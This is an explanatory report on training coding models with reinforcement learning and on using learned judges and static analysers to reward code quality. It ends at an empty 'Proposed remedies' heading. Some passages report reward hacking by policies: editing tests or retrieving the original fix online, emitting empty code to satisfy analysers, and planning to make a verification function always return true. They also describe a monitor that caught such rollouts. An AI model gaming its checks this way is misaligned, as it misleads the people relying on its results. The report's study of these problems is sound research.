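# Fuzzy verifiers for reinforcement learning: rewarding code quality and maintainability with learned judges

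## How coding models are trained on test results

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of coding models (language models that write and edit programs) use this method heavily, and most of the scores come from automated tests. These tests check what a program does, but not whether another developer or model could later read it and change it safely.

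A fuzzy verifier is a grader that scores qualities such as readability and maintainability by judgement. It may be a model trained on people's preferences between pieces of code, or a language model that applies written criteria. It can be used to reward readable code as well as working code, but its judgements can be wrong in ways that test results cannot, and training tends to find the mistakes that increase the reward.

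### One training step

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on a known input and compares the result with a known answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The task asks for a Python function `fib(n)` that returns the nth number, and unit tests check the answer. They might look like this:

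```python
assert fib(0) == 0
assert fib(1) == 1
assert fib(10) == 55
```

Each line stops with an error if the two sides differ. A function that gets through all three lines passes.

Tasks for current models are much larger, and developers often make them from the history of real software. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen language-model team, describes one such pipeline. It starts with a pull request (a proposed code change) on the code-hosting site GitHub that the project's maintainers accepted and that is linked to a report of the problem it solved. The pipeline separates the fix from its tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and packages everything in a container, an isolated environment with the software the project needs. A script runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The pipeline keeps a task only if the tests fail on the broken project and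 pass once the original fix is in place.

Training on these tasks is a loop. The trainer gives a task to the policy, the usual name for the model being trained. The policy attempts the task several times, and the attempts differ because a language model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. On a repository task, a rollout includes every command the policy ran and every file it opened, along with the final code. The tests then run on the final code from each rollout, and the rollout gets a numerical reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, though some set-ups use the fraction of tests passed. Finally, an optimisation algorithm changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the trainer moves on to the next task.

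A common algorithm for that last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which scores each rollout relative to the others on the same task. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, credit it to Shao and colleagues and give its central quantity, the advantage. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

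Take a group of four rollouts in which two pass. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1 for the two passes and −1 for the two failures. Other groups of four work out as follows:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
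| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(Some software divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation. The first row then gives ±0.87, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Every token in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one, within limits. In the version Robeyns and Aitchison ran, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen to 1.28 times the old value or fallen to 0.8 times it, and a small penalty helps keep the policy close to a fixed reference model. Rare successes matter so much in this scheme because a single pass is reinforced more strongly than either of two passes would be, as the second row of the table shows.

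The third row matters most for code quality. When all four rollouts pass, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. Strictly, the formula gives 0/0, but implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes each advantage zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update apart from the small drift penalty. One of the four solutions might be a clean ten-line function and another might be tangled and hard to maintain, but the policy learns nothing from the difference. The same is true in a mixed group, where both passing solutions get an advantage of +1.

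People who build training tasks know that a task can be too hard or too easy to be useful. For the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at startups that sell such tasks. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the policy solves about 70 per cent of the time may be ready to discard. One researcher also told them that, even when several solutions all pass, some are better engineered than others.

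Adding a quality score to the reward would separate the passing rollouts, so the all-pass group would provide a training signal again. But GRPO rescales the reward differences within a group, even when they are tiny. Suppose all four solutions pass, a grader gives them quality scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.69, and their rewards are otherwise equal. The standard deviation is then about 0.011, and the advantages run from −1.34 to +1.34, larger than those in the group where half the solutions were broken. If the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 reflects only the grader's inconsistency, it still affects the policy update as strongly as a real difference in quality would.

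### Why tests, and how they go wrong

Unit tests work well in this training loop. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025) gives three conditions for a task on which a model can practise: it can be restarted, many attempts are practical, and an automated process can reward each one. A coding task with unit tests meets all three. A test also returns the same result every time if the program and its environment behave predictably, and persuasive comments do not affect that result. A comment claiming that a broken function works will not make `fib(10)` return 55. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and recommends running the code as the main reward wherever possible. It classes whole-repository tasks as resource-intensive to check, so many attempts are most practical on small, self-contained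 problems.

Training on test results relies on some tasks being much easier to verify than to solve, an asymmetry Wei describes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. The Qwen Team thinks this asymmetry is now reversing for coding agents, because models easily produce elaborate solutions but nobody can reliably confirm that a solution does what its user wanted. The two views differ less than they seem to, because running a test suite is still easy. The Qwen Team's concern is that code can pass the tests without satisfying the user.

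A test suite can be wrong in two directions. A false positive is an incorrect solution that passes, and a false negative is a correct one that fails. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a simple account of what such errors do to training. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of incorrect solutions that pass and $\rho^-$ the share of correct solutions that fail. A correct solution then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and an incorrect one earns $\rho^+$, so the gap between them, which is all a group comparison can use, shrinks from 1 to

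$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, $J$ is 0.7, so the signal is weaker but still favours correct solutions. At $J = 0$ the tests give no information about correctness, and below zero they favour incorrect solutions.

Some of these errors come from defects in the task itself. *The Verification Horizon* describes instructions that refer to private Slack discussions, and tests that hard-code a typing error as the expected output. Such defects were much more common in tasks the policy never solved than in tasks it usually solved, so a zero pass rate is poor evidence that a problem is hard. The Qwen Team used a language-model agent to filter out bad tasks. Training on the rest improved results on two of three public benchmarks and left the third about the same.

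Errors that the policy learns to exploit are more troublesome, because $\rho^+$ then grows during training. Raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined realistic bugs in automatic checkers for mathematics, structured tool calls and code, and found that search and simple reinforcement learning could exploit them to get high reward with low correctness. The Qwen Team saw something similar at scale, with a policy that could edit the tests or look up the original fix online. Rollouts that retrieved a ready-made solution made up 4.3 per cent of all rollouts, but they passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent overall.

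The team then added a monitor that read the whole record of each rollout and penalised suspicious ones. On three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, the average share of attempts that passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, and the share that passed cleanly rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent. The overall pass rate fell from about 69 to 61 per cent, so someone looking only at test results would have preferred the policy that cheated. However, the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so any cheating it missed would count as clean.

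### Verifiers, fuzzy and otherwise

A verifier is any procedure, such as a test suite, that checks an output and returns a score. A fuzzy verifier bases its score on a learned model's judgement, so it can be wrong or inconsistent even when its own code has no bugs.

"Fuzzy" is an informal term that researchers use loosely for tasks that lack a clean check. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pairs it with "hard-to-verify" and finds it useful to ban both words from conversation. The term is unrelated to fuzzy logic and to fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs to expose bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends fuzzing verifiers before training begins. Papers tend to use other names. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses the term "semi-verifiable rewards" where a model decides whether a response meets each item on a list.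 *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses "learned verifiers", which may return a single yes or no for the whole response or one for each requirement.

Three kinds of grader can score code quality: static analysers, reward models and judges. Only the last two are fuzzy. A static analyser inspects source code by fixed rules without running it. It reports every unused import, for example, but cannot assess anything its rules leave out. A reward model is trained, usually on pairs of better and worse outputs, to return a single number. It can learn preferences that nobody has written down, but its score comes without reasons. A judge is a language model prompted to assess an output, often with a rubric, which is a list of written and usually weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. A judge can assess, for example, whether each function name describes what the function does. Masud and colleagues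 group static analysers with tests because both are deterministic. They put learned evaluators in a separate family and warn that their scores may drift as the underlying models change.

*The Verification Horizon* compares graders by how easily they scale, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how reliable they remain as the policy improves. Tests scale well and remain fairly reliable, but they capture only a small part of the intent. Language-model judges also scale and capture more of the intent, but an improving policy can exploit them. Expert human reviewers capture intent and resist gaming, but nobody can hire enough of them to grade every rollout.

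### What counts as code quality

The usual reference for defining software quality is the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, whose second edition appeared in November 2023 as ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023). It divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics. Unit tests mostly address the first, functional suitability, which concerns whether the product does what its users need. The others are performance efficiency (which includes speed), security, maintainability, reliability, safety, flexibility, compatibility with other products, and interaction capability, which the previous edition called usability. This report is mainly about maintainability, including readability.

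The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), which adopts the international text unchanged, defines maintainability as a product's capability "to be modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". It has five parts:

- modularity, so that a change to one component does little to the others;
- reusability in other systems;
- analysability, the ease of working out what a change would affect, why something fails, or which part to edit;
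- modifiability without new defects or a loss of existing quality;
- testability.

Analysability is the closest named quality to readability, since a developer who cannot follow the code cannot diagnose it. The phrase "intended maintainers" can also include maintainers that are not people, and Robeyns and Aitchison worry about generated code that neither expert engineers nor language models could maintain.

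A note in the standard allows maintainability to mean either a property of the code itself or the experience of the people who maintain it. Static analysers, reward models and judges all assess the first, because they look at the code as it stands. Assessing the second requires waiting to see what happens when somebody has to change the code. Maintainability is also the only one of the nine characteristics that the standard does not list as a significant influence on the product's primary users. Poor maintainability instead affects the people and models that open the source code later.

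## Why tests cannot score readability and maintainability

Two programs that return the same results on every input in a test suite earn the same reward, even if one takes a minute to understand and the other takes an hour.

### Two functions with the same reward

Suppose a task asks for a function that prices a parcel. Each region has a rate per kilogram, and every parcel also carries a handling fee of 3. One rollout ends with this code:

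```python
HANDLING_FEE = 3
RATE_PER_KILO = {"north": 4, "south": 5, "east": 6, "west": 7, "island": 12}

def shipping_cost(region, kilos):
    return kilos * RATE_PER_KILO[region] + HANDLING_FEE
```

Another rollout on the same task ends with this:

```python
def shipping_cost(region, kilos):
    if region == "north":
        discount = kilos * 4
        return discount + 3
    elif region == "south":
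        discount = kilos * 5
        return discount + 3
    elif region == "east":
        discount = kilos * 6
        return discount + 3
    elif region == "west":
        discount = kilos * 7
        return discount + 3
    elif region == "island":
        discount = kilos * 12
        return discount + 3
```

The tests cover every region:

```python
assert shipping_cost("north", 2) == 11
assert shipping_cost("south", 1) == 8
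assert shipping_cost("east", 3) == 21
assert shipping_cost("west", 2) == 17
assert shipping_cost("island", 1) == 15
```

Both functions pass all five tests, so both rollouts earn a reward of 1 and GRPO gives them the same advantage. The second function repeats nearly the same two lines five times and stores a charge in a variable named `discount`, but neither flaw changes the price it computes.

If a region is not on the list, the first function stops with an error and the second returns `None`, Python's empty value. One more test would catch this difference, but no test would catch the misleading name.

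Suppose the carrier raises the handling fee from 3 to 4. A developer changes one number at the top of the first function, but has to find and change five in the second. If they miss the last one, island parcels keep the old price until somebody notices. Adding a real discount would cause a different problem, because the code already uses that name for something else. Five edits in one short function are little work, and a language model could make them in seconds. The work grows when the copies are in different files and nobody knows how many there are.

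### Why more tests do not help

Readability is a property of a program's text, and tests only use its behaviour. Write $p(x)$ for the output of program $p$ on input $x$. A test suite with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ computes its reward from the outputs alone:

$$R(p) = g\big(p(x_1), \dots, p(x_n)\big)$$

If another program $q$ gives the same outputs on those inputs, then $R(q) = R(p)$. Adding inputs can only separate programs that behave differently on some input. For example, if a developer renames the variable `discount` to `weight_charge`, the function becomes easier to read, but its output stays the same for every possible input. Someone could write a test that opens the source file and counts repeated lines, but that would be a small static analyser.

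Maintainability raises a further difficulty, because its cost comes later and depends on changes that nobody has requested yet. One way to write the expected cost of maintaining a program is

$$M(p) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\operatorname{cost}(c, p)$$

where $c$ runs over possible future changes and $P(c)$ is the chance that each one comes up. The trainer does not know these chances when the rollout needs its reward. For the change in the handling fee, the first function wins by one edit to five. But suppose every region soon needs its own formula, with island parcels priced by volume and free delivery for heavy parcels in the north. The table of rates would then have to go, while the five branches would offer a ready place for each new rule. The first function would still be easier to read, but much of its advantage in modifiability would disappear. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, describes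 a benchmark called SlopCodeBench in which agents repeatedly extend their own solutions, so that some later changes become part of the task.

The standard also varies from project to project. `fib(10)` is 55 in every project, but whether the 3 in `discount + 3` needs a name depends on who will maintain the code. Some projects write such rules down for their coding agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "never use magic numbers", meaning numbers without a name to explain them. The second function breaks that rule ten times, which wouldn't matter in a script that its author will run once and delete.

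### Speed and security are different

Tests can measure some qualities beyond correctness, such as speed. A program's speed shows when it runs, so a trainer can measure it with a timer or add a time limit to the tests. Kadam cites EffiBench, a benchmark on which GPT-4's code took an average of 3.12 times as long to run as human-written reference solutions. Ordinary unit tests would miss this difference, but adding a timer would catch it.

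Tests can also check some aspects of security. The benchmark BaxBench runs real attacks against server programs that models write, and the attacks succeeded on around half of each model's functionally correct programs. The original tests were again incomplete, but someone could write the missing ones.

Even speed takes some care to measure. When Kadam re-ran techniques for making code more efficient, about half the cases showed a shorter running time with no improvement in the number of instructions executed. Running a program can at least measure its speed, but not its readability, which depends on how a person or another model understands the code. Tests can partly measure modifiability, because a trainer can request a change and then test the result, but the trainer first has to decide which change to request.

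None of this rules out tests as an indirect measure. If correct code were usually readable as well, rewarding correctness might be enough.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

The most direct evidence comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR recruited four active maintainers of the open-source Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written pull requests for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The maintainers did not know which pull requests came from a model. They either accepted each pull request or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection.

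Maintainers do not always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. The adjusted acceptance rate was still on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

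Poor code quality explains only part of this gap. The maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or failed to fix the issue, and better tests might have caught those. The share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but the reasons for rejection changed. On many issues where the older model had failed the tests, the newer model's patch passed them and fell short only on code quality. Training on test results alone gives no signal for fixing those remaining problems.

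Unlike a human contributor, the models had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that their projects normally run. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening over time. The trend was no longer statistically significant when METR kept only the models that had led the benchmark on release.

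METR had made a smaller comparison in August 2025, with 18 tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers. Those tasks were much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. METR therefore does not treat the two sets of results as strictly comparable.

The reviewers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, although each had once been good enough for its project. They judged the average human patch to be about 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable, so the disagreement seems to have been mostly about finishing touches. A fuzzy verifier trained to predict what maintainers will accept therefore has no single right answer to learn.

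### Pass rates across models

The evidence is mixed on whether models that pass more tests also write cleaner code. Kadam cites a preprint that found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions, but treats it as weaker evidence because it comes from Sonar, which sells a static analyser. In Kadam's own comparison of thirteen current models, maintainability rose with capability.

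Even a strong correlation across models would not help a trainer distinguish between several passing attempts by the same model. Benchmarks have the same problem when scores approach the maximum. By September 2026 the leading system had reached 97 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which leaves little room to distinguish between the best models.

### What happens to projects that adopt AI tools

Several studies have looked at whole projects, mostly using difference-in-differences. Suppose warnings from a static analyser rise by 40 per cent in projects that adopt a tool and by 10 per cent in similar projects that do not. The tool's estimated effect is the difference, about 30 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool, which nobody can check directly.

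*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It matched 806 GitHub projects that had committed a Cursor settings file with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The adopters added much more code for a month or two, and then the gain faded. Warnings rose by 30 per cent and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 42 per cent, and these increases lasted. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly, but the tool behind that measure usually counts only blocks of at least ten repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens, so the copied branches in the parcel example would be far too short to count.

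The warning and complexity figures are totals for a whole codebase, so they grow as it does. When He and colleagues controlled for codebase size and the pace of development, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9 per cent higher. The 9 per cent figure is therefore a better estimate than 42 per cent of how much harder the code itself became to follow. Higher complexity and more warnings also predicted less new code the following month, as one would expect if poor code slows later work.

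These results are observational. A settings file shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much they used it, and 382 of the 806 projects may have used other AI tools. Teams that adopt early may also differ in skill or habits that the matching could not capture. One check supports a real effect, since the quality changes were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings also made at least 80 per cent of the commits. He and colleagues suggest that models may write over-complicated code "perhaps because training objectives prioritize passing tests". They could not test this because they do not know which models the projects used or how developers edited the output.

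*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same approach to agents that write whole pull requests with little supervision. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then divided that study's projects by whether they had committed any AI configuration, such as rules, coding standards or tool settings for the agent. They built a classifier to recognise these files on 441 private repositories from 27 organisations, two-thirds of which had no AI configuration. The code quality results come from the open-source projects, and the last two rows below cover only those that had not used an AI code editor before adopting an agent.

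| Study and group | Change in warnings | Change in complexity |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Cursor adopters | +30% | +42% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, agent adopters | about +18% | about +39% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, no AI configuration | +24% | +53% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, some AI configuration | +14% | +27% |

Complexity rose about twice as much in projects without configuration as in projects with it, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that a page or two of written standards halves the increase. The two estimates differ by only about 1.3 standard errors if treated as independent, so the gap could be due to chance. Fewer than 4 per cent of the configured projects in this comparison had committed their files before the month they adopted an agent, and some may have added them because quality was already falling. Configured projects were also more popular,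 and their teams may have reviewed code more strictly or used better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

Other large datasets give less cause for concern. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 90 days of maintenance on 37,623 pull requests from five commercial coding agents and from matched human contributors. None of the agents imposed a higher maintenance burden per line than the humans did. Developers reverted Codex's changes at half the human rate and Devin's at 1.3 times that rate. This study is also observational, and 90 days is a short time for maintenance problems to appear. Its results conflict less with the Cursor study than they first seem to, because much of the increase in warnings in that study came from more code, not from worse code per line.

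The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied company data on 100,000 software engineers. According to Jellyfish, the engineering-analytics company that supplied the data, a preliminary version covering 500 companies found faster coding and no apparent loss of quality, but no significant increase in features shipped. Company records like these mostly track events such as pull requests and their timing, so a badly written function has no effect on them until somebody has to change it.

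*Echoes of AI* (2025) tested that later step directly. Some developers wrote code with an AI assistant and others without one, and a further group then extended the code. When the original author habitually used AI, the later developers probably felt less productive, but the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.46 standard deviations worse to 2.31 better. Developers with AI tended to write methods with several logical paths, and later changes often added another, while those without it tended to write smaller methods and pass more values between them. The people who extended the AI-assisted code also simplified it more often, removing overly complex methods in 20 per cent of solutions, compared with 9 per cent in the other group.

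## Static analysis as a reward, and how quality scores are combined with tests

A static analyser can provide a reward for code quality without a human or learned judge. A short formula converts its list of rule violations into a score that is as repeatable as a test result. The trainer still has to decide how much this score should count relative to the test results, and that decision matters just as much when the quality score comes from a language model.

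### Turning warnings into a score

Robeyns and Aitchison built a Python library that runs several existing analysers together. Pylint reports missing documentation, badly formed names and functions with too many arguments. Radon measures complexity, Vulture finds unused code, Bandit finds common security mistakes, and MyPy checks types, the kinds of value that functions accept and return. Robeyns and Aitchison added their own checks for problems such as endless loops and slow string handling. The library sorts findings into five levels of severity, which carry weights of 0.5 (informational), 1 (low), 2.5 (medium), 5 (high) and 10 (critical). If $N_s$ is the number of findings at severity $s$ and $w_s$ is the weight, then

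$$W = \sum_s w_s N_s \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}$$

A program with no findings scores 1. One low-severity finding halves the score, and one critical finding cuts it to 0.09. The score falls steeply at first and then levels off, so fixing a low-severity problem adds 0.5 if it was the only one but less than 0.01 if $W$ was 10. Because $W$ is a total, a long program tends to score lower than a short one even when it is no worse per line. The analysis takes well under a second per rollout.

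In the parcel example, Pylint's naming check would accept `discount`, because it checks the form of a name and not whether the name suits the value. Pylint also reports a missing docstring (a short description at the top of a function), but adding one that only repeats the function's name clears the finding.

The full reward adds two other parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

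The format part checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of code, and the correctness part is the share of tests passed.

### Results on three small models

Robeyns and Aitchison found the problems in standard benchmarks too simple to show differences in quality. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones, most of them with poor starter code for the model to improve, and used 200 of these to train three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with GRPO. A control version of each model had the same training without the quality term. Averages on problems held back from training were:

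| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with quality reward | Correctness, control | Correctness, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Quality rose in all three models. Correctness rose in Qwen, hardly changed in Llama, and fell by more than a quarter in OLMo. The paper concludes that quality improved "without any degradation in the functional correctness", but its figures support that only for Qwen and Llama. The OLMo result could be chance, since the paper gives no margins of error for the averages, but the reward also encouraged this trade-off. OLMo's quality gain of 0.073 added 0.037 to the reward, while its correctness loss of 0.088 subtracted 0.026, so the net effect was a slightly higher reward.

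To check that the policy had not learned only to score well with the analysers, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of solutions, one from each version of Qwen, without revealing which was which. The annotators preferred the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6 per cent of 159 comparisons (95 per cent interval 71.6 to 84.3). This is good evidence that people could see a difference, but weaker evidence of what caused their preference, because the quality-trained Qwen also passed more tests and some annotators may have noticed bugs in the other version's solutions. Robeyns and Aitchison did not run this comparison for Llama or OLMo.

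In one published example, the trained policy dropped an unused import and added type annotations and an early return for empty input. In another, it introduced two faults that the analysers check for. It annotated a function as returning an integer, but the function returns the text "Overflow" for large products, and it imported a module that the function never uses.

### Clean code that does not work

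The weights allow a broken program to beat a working one. Take a correct, well-formatted solution with four low-severity findings, so that $W = 4$ and its quality score is 0.2. Its reward is

$$0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

A well-formatted solution with no findings that fails every test earns

$$0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.7$$

If these two rollouts formed a group, GRPO would make the broken one more likely. A fully correct solution scores higher than clean but useless code only when $W$ is below 1.5, so two low-severity findings are enough to make the correct solution score lower.

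Rewarding quality alone led to an extreme version of this problem in early experiments by a team from the University of California, San Diego, Microsoft Research and CausalFlow. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* that the model learned to produce empty code or comments, since an analyser reports no faults in an empty file. Kadam cites a separate study in which effectively empty output scored 100 per cent on a standard maintainability index.

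Yao and colleagues responded with REAL, which averages the share of tests passed with a score that is 1 if an analyser finds no problems and 0 otherwise. Code that does not run gets −1. They tested versions of this reward with Qwen2.5-Coder models on programming problems, with MyPy as the measure of maintainability. The figures below are percentages of 519 test problems.

| Model and reward | Passes all tests | No MyPy findings | Both |
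|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5B, tests only | 25.0 | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.5B, quality only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.5B, both | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 |
| 7B, before training | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| 7B, tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| 7B, quality only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| 7B, both | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

With a quality-only reward, nearly all the smallest model's programs were clean but hardly any worked, roughly as the early experiments would predict. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only 2.5 percentage points of correctness under the same reward, so this reward does not always cause such a collapse. Training on tests alone left maintainability about the same, but on a different set of tasks, which involved database queries, it cut the share of the 7B model's programs that passed the security analyser from 88 to 6 per cent.

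The combined reward looks excellent here, and at 7B it loses no correctness compared with training on tests alone. But MyPy mostly checks types, and Yao and colleagues used it both to train the models and to measure the result. A missing type annotation counts as a finding, so a policy could probably achieve much of the rise from 16 to 92 per cent by adding annotations. That is a real but narrow improvement, and MyPy would not flag `discount`.

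### Weighted sums and gates

Robeyns and Aitchison and the REAL team both used a weighted sum. Let $c$ be the share of tests passed and $q$ the quality score. A weighted sum is

$$R = w_c\,c + w_q\,q$$

Making $w_c$ larger than $w_q$ prevents a solution that fails every test from beating one that passes them all. But if solutions get partial credit for tests, an incorrect one can still beat a correct one. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a solution that passes eight tests out of ten and has a perfect quality score gets 0.88, while one that passes all ten and has a quality score of 0.5 gets 0.80.

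A gate removes the trade altogether by counting quality only once the code has passed:

$$R = \begin{cases} w_c\,c + w_q\,q & \text{if all tests pass} \\ w_c\,c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If Robeyns and Aitchison had added a gate to their reward, the correct solution with $W = 4$ would still have earned 0.6, but the clean failure would have earned only the 0.2 for its format.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the policy often concentrates on the easy one, however the two are weighted. Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better than giving the hard one more weight. The experiments used mathematics problems, with accuracy as the hard reward and a limit on answer length as the easy one. Analyser scores also seem to be easier to earn than correctness. In one example from the REAL experiments,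 the policy learned to build database queries safely while it was still writing the wrong query, and the quality reward levelled off before the correctness reward did.

In their survey of reward design, Masud and colleagues advise against any weighted sum in which a secondary score can offset failed tests, though fixed weighted sums are common in the work they reviewed. Their main example of gating the secondary score instead is Posterior-GRPO, which gives credit for good reasoning only when the resulting code runs correctly.

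Multiplying the scores is a softer alternative. If the test result $c$ is pass-or-fail, its product with the quality score, $c \times q$, is zero for every failure, so it behaves like a gate. However, a correct program with a very low quality score gets almost as little reward as a broken one. Using $c \times (1 + q)$ avoids this. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared multiplication with addition for a different pair of scores, the quality and variety of a model's written answers. Multiplication did slightly better on one benchmark and about the same on others, and it didn't require putting the two scores on a common scale.

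Gates also have drawbacks. A policy that rarely passes the tests gets almost no training on quality, because failing code earns nothing for being clean. A model like OLMo, which passed fewer than a third of its tests on average, would have had little to learn from. A gate is also only as reliable as its tests. Kadam cites a training run in which an agent planned to get past the tests by making a verification function always return true. Such a one-line function passes the gate and would probably score well on static analysis too.

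The evidence for gating maintainability scores on tests is still mostly indirect. Neither Robeyns and Aitchison nor Yao and colleagues tried a gate, and the NVIDIA comparison concerned the length of mathematical answers. The argument for a gate is still strong, because a weighted sum can reward a policy for breaking working code, while a gate can do so only if the tests are wrong.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

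A gate handles groups in which some rollouts fail. When all of them pass, the quality score alone determines the update, and GRPO's normalization turns even tiny score differences into large advantages. If a judge scores four passing rollouts 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

Giving quality a smaller weight does not help in such a group. If every rollout earns 1 for passing plus $\lambda q_i$ for quality, then

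$$A_i = \frac{(1+\lambda q_i) - (1+\lambda \bar{q})}{\lambda\,\operatorname{std}(q)} = \frac{q_i - \bar{q}}{\operatorname{std}(q)}$$

and $\lambda$ disappears. (*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) states the general rule, that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive constant or adding one to them leaves the advantages unchanged.) In a mixed group the weight does matter. Take $\lambda = 0.1$ and two passing solutions with quality scores of 0.8 and 0.9. If the other two rollouts fail, the advantages of the passing pair differ by less than 0.02. If the other two also pass, again with scores of 0.8 and 0.9, the difference is 2, more than a hundred times as large. So as a policy gets better at passing tests, more of its training comes from the quality grader at full strength, however small a weight the trainer chose.

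Li and colleagues describe the effect by splitting each reward into a true value $f_i$ and an error $\varepsilon_i$ with variance $\tau^2$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same total spread, and the share of that spread that comes from error is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

Noise accounts for about half the variance in four solutions' scores if their true differences in quality are about as large as the random variation in the judge's scoring, and for all of it if the solutions are equally good. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a matching result for the weight update, in which the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the update's direction is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Halving the standard deviation of the scores therefore quadruples that minimum, other things being equal.

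Random errors partly cancel over thousands of groups, so they mainly slow learning down, but a consistent bias does not cancel. If a judge scores code with long comments slightly higher, the division turns that slight preference into a strong one.

Static analysers have no random error, but GRPO magnifies small differences in their scores too. Suppose four correct solutions are identical in quality except that one has a single informational finding, the mildest kind. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's reward, three get 1.0 and the fourth gets about 0.83. The fourth then has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it alone had failed a pass-or-fail test.

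### Proposed remedies

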